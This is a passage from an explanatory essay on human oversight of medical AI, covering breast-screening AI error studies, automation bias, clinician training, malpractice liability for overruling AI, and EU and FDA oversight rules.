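In practice, AI and human errors are partly related, but the two seem to miss different kinds of cancer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on 95 cancers, of which the AI missed 8 and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. Seven of the AI's 8 appeared as a mass on the image, compared with 7 of the 15 that people missed. These numbers are small, and an extra reader also raises more false suspicions. Someone has to settle these, usually in a conference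 where people know what the AI flagged, so wrong AI advice can influence the decision again at that stage.

Technical problems can also disrupt a division of labour. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in the Scottish region of Grampian, a software fault kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI, and the AI's exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260. These were more than a third of the women in the study. A clinic that had cut its staff to match the AI's share of the work would not have the staff to read their images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British sites, its cutoff needed recalibrating because the images differed from earlier ones. A deferral rule tuned on the old images would have assigned some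 women's images wrongly between the AI and human readers.

### The cancers that the AI clears

In the AI group of the German study, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms "normal". Radiologists still read them and found 20 cancers, about one in 7,700. If the tag had been the final decision, screening would have missed all 20. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this and found that the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, rather than 17.6 per cent higher, and that radiologists would have had 56.7 per cent less to read. A health service could accept that trade-off. But the 20 women would have been given the all-clear and not examined again until the next round, unless they noticed a symptom.

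The published counts don't settle whether the "normal" tag made radiologists less watchful when they did read a tagged mammogram. In the control group, the AI rated 107,164 mammograms "normal", but radiologists read them in software without AI support. They found 25 cancers among these, about one in 4,300, which is nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Less watchful reading in the AI group could explain this difference, but radiologists using the AI viewer recalled slightly more of the women with this tag (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), which doesn't fit that explanation. Radiologists also chose which mammograms to read in which viewer, and with so few cancers, the difference in detection rates is barely larger than chance would produce.

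These counts leave out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* suggests how many there may be. In Norway, the 70 per cent of mammograms with the lowest AI scores included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Clearing these mammograms automatically would have lost the 107 and still not caught the 625, which two radiologists had already passed. Twelve of the 107 had looked clearly suspicious to both radiologists, so the AI misses some cancers that people find easy to spot.

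Having radiologists read a sample of the mammograms the AI cleared would be a weak check on the AI. At the German rate, a 5 per cent sample of the 154,891 would contain one cancer on average, so the AI could start missing twice as many cancers without anyone noticing. Linking screening records to cancer registries would reveal more, but only after two or three years.

### Training people to catch errors

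Most clinicians who use AI have had no formal training in it. In a survey of 1,007 American clinicians, 89 per cent had used AI at work in the past year, but only 20 per cent had ever been formally trained in it (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

A general course on what AI can and can't do is the easiest kind to provide, but the evidence that it works is poor. The physicians in Qazi's trial had taken such a course and still followed planted errors. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on AI's limits and then a case to diagnose before and after consulting a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 improved and 26 got worse. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed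 the influence but apparently could not tell whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy. Neither study had an untrained group, so neither can show whether the teaching helped.

In a 2000 simulated-flight experiment comparing crews with individuals, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning about this bias can remind people to check a message, but when the automation misses a problem, there is no message to check.

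Practice on known AI errors works better than a warning alone. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the aid's failures, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. A much briefer version of this practice made no difference in Beck's annotation experiment. Neither study tested professionals in their own work.

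Feedback on their own mistakes could teach experts which errors a particular system makes. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that people and AI did better together in studies that revealed the right answer after each case. The AI's explanations were associated with better results when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. But few studies gave feedback, and those that did differed from the rest in many other ways.

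The physicians in Vinas's study learned every patient's outcome and still tended to believe the meaningless labels, because they could not tell from a recovery whether the label had been right. Experts probably need to be shown their specific errors, such as a cancer that both the radiologist and the AI missed. Airports do something similar with simulated bombs, using software that alerts screeners as soon as they miss one. A hospital could mix old cases that its AI got wrong into some radiologists' work, and compare those radiologists with colleagues who did not receive the cases.

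### Accountable for what?

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested this with students on a simulated flight task in which an automated aid sometimes failed. They held some students accountable for overall performance, others for decision accuracy, response speed or how well they tracked a target, and one group for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not.

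Hospitals and control rooms also choose what to measure. A ward that records how quickly nurses answer alarms, but not whether they dismiss alarms correctly, resembles the speed condition.

The result did not clearly hold for professionals. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots, telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps most pilots already feel as responsible as an experimenter could make them, or perhaps careful pilots are more likely to describe themselves as accountable. With only 25 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

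### When disagreeing is a legal risk

A malpractice suit also holds a doctor accountable, but mostly after something has gone wrong, and the AI's output may then count against her. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, 23 November) that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had contradicted the radiologist. The finding comes from *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025.

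The 1,334 participants were American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers varied what the AI had found.

| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
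|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors learned how often its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist had not accepted a correct AI finding, her result was worse than with no AI, by 17 percentage points in one case and 14 in the other. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, she was only a little better off than with no AI. Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something an AI has correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

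The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. If software detected the bleed, it was probably visible, and the radiologist has less excuse for missing it. But software that flags many harmless spots will also flag some real abnormalities, and the jurors saw only a case in which it was right. Telling jurors the software's error rate helped the radiologist a great deal in the brain bleed case and much less in the lung cancer case.

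Earlier work suggests the same. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who had followed or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended a standard dose, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting it than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they judged physicians no less harshly for rejecting it than for accepting it.

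The two experiments together suggest that jurors may forgive a doctor for following an AI she thinks is wrong and punish her for overruling it. The pressure to follow the AI is strongest when it flags something. If she orders another scan and it is clear, the patient has lost time and money but seldom has grounds for a large claim. Each flag she dismisses, however, may leave a record. The German radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. An American radiologist in their place could decide it is safer to recall everyone the software flags, and her own judgement would then add little.

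However, these were individuals who read summaries, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury. Bettelheim notes that courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. The research can't show how often doctors change a decision for fear of a lawsuit.

A clinic can reduce the risk through the way it organises the reading. A 2026 study in *Nature Health* by the same researchers found that double-checking the AI's results could improve how jurors see a radiologist's care. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that this study used the same hypothetical case as the earlier one. But double-checking takes time that the AI was supposed to save.

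In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when an AI product harms a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A shield that protected only doctors who followed the AI would give them one more reason to follow it. To avoid that, the shield would also have to cover doctors who disagreed with the AI for good reasons.

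### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

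These rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices.

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes mammography AI. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because she has too little time for such a review. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and now generally tolerates software that offers a single recommendation, if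 only one is clinically appropriate.

Both sets of rules assume that a person who can review and override advice will catch its errors. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. In his view, the rules therefore make flawed software look safe and shift the blame to the person using it. Many of the experiments support him. The nurses in Ohio State's experiment, for example, could have checked the prediction against the data on their screens but still made mistakes. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently hold the physician more liable than the AI's vendor, the hospital or the regulator.

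The objection is strong against a rule that a hospital can satisfy by putting a name on a form. But Article 14 calls for *effective* oversight, and a company or hospital can test whether its oversight is effective. Green himself proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The FDA already recommends studies that compare clinicians with and without software that marks abnormalities on medical images. Joint Activity Testing would extend such studies to cases where the AI fails.

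If overseers catch about 80 per cent of wrong advice, a test of this kind needs only about 60 independent cases with wrong advice to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. Waiting for that many errors in normal use would take about 6,000 cases if the system is right 99 per cent of the time, so the testers have to plant errors. They also have to include correct advice, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every error. People who know they are being tested are more alert than on an ordinary night shift, so the hospital would have to slip some of the planted cases into routine work, with a safeguard that keeps them from affecting patients.
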